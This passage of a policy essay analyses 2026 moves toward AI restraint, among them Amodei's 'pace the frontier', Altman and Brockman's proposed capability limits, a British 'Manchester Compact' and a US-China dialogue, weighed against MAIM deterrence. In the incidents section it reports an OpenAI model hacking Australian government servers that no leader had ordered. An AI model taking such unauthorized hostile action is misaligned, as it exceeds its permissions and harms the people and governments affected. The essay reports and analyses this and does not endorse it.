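Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" is the clearest move toward restraint by a prominent hawk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with it, according to The Straits Times, though the paper's columnist Catherine Thorbecke called the phrase "incredibly hollow". Pacing would rely partly on verification through the outside checks Anthropic has since proposed, but mostly on companies trusting one another to slow down.

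If Chinese companies don't take part, hawks can object that slowing down would give up the American lead. Labs that are six months ahead and slow to half the Chinese pace would lose their lead in a year. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic wants, would last two to four years. Amodei can favor both pacing and export controls without contradiction, because a longer lead gives American labs more time to go slowly. Cooperation advocates would see this policy as only half of what is needed, since it restrains one country and tries to hold back the other.

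Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more definite form of restraint on November 30. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This goes further than MAIM requires, since Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually allow a supervised recursion. But the limits are voluntary, so a company that expected to win the race could withdraw.

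The same day, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks would make it rely less on trust than the Shenzhen guardrails, if governments agreed on who would do them. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a strict compact unlikely.

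All of these plans involve some kind of restraint, and Altman and Brockman's limits come close to MAIM's aim. But none of the plans, as announced, uses MAIM's method of threatening projects that go ahead. A government could adopt every one of them without preparing to sabotage anything or leaving its own data centers exposed.

### Incidents, progress and politics

Alarming events are a simpler explanation for the moves toward restraint. On September 9 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies in a post of gambling with people's lives. Smith shows the post with 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Calls for stricter regulation grew over the following weeks, before the governments announced their dialogue.

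On September 18, CNN reported that false AI-generated intelligence had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A week later, during Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised for the first time the prospect of an AI system committing a hostile act that no political leader had ordered.

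A communication channel and human control over military operations are natural responses to incidents like these. If fear of sabotage had prompted the talks, the governments would more likely have discussed automated AI research, data center security or what each would do about a rival's recursion. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention none of these. Secret talks might have covered them, but Trump said the leaders never defined "minimum", which makes a detailed secret bargain less likely.

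The guardrails don't address every incident equally well. Humans planned the operation against the Chinese ship, so Bessent's rule would not have prevented it.

Faster progress in AI explains the companies' proposals better than deterrence does. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI could see from their own models' results a reason to slow down, without any threat from Beijing. They also had commercial reasons to prefer rules that they had helped write and that their competitors would follow.

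Politics mattered too. Trump and Xi were already trying to improve relations through trade, and Trump went to Shenzhen soon after his party lost control of Congress. The Korea Times reported that analysts thought he wanted to bolster his standing. An undefined promise on AI let both leaders announce progress without settling the dispute over chips.

Deterrence thinking may still have had some influence, but Hendrycks's contacts at Musk's AI company and in Washington show only that he had the opportunity to influence people. The incidents and the acceleration, by contrast, fit both the timing and the content of the new proposals.

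An American lead in AI frightens China and reassures the United States, but an AI system that attacks a network without orders is a problem for both, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A hawk can therefore support a hotline without trusting China to stay out of a race, and a cooperation advocate can support it even though it would not stop either country from racing.
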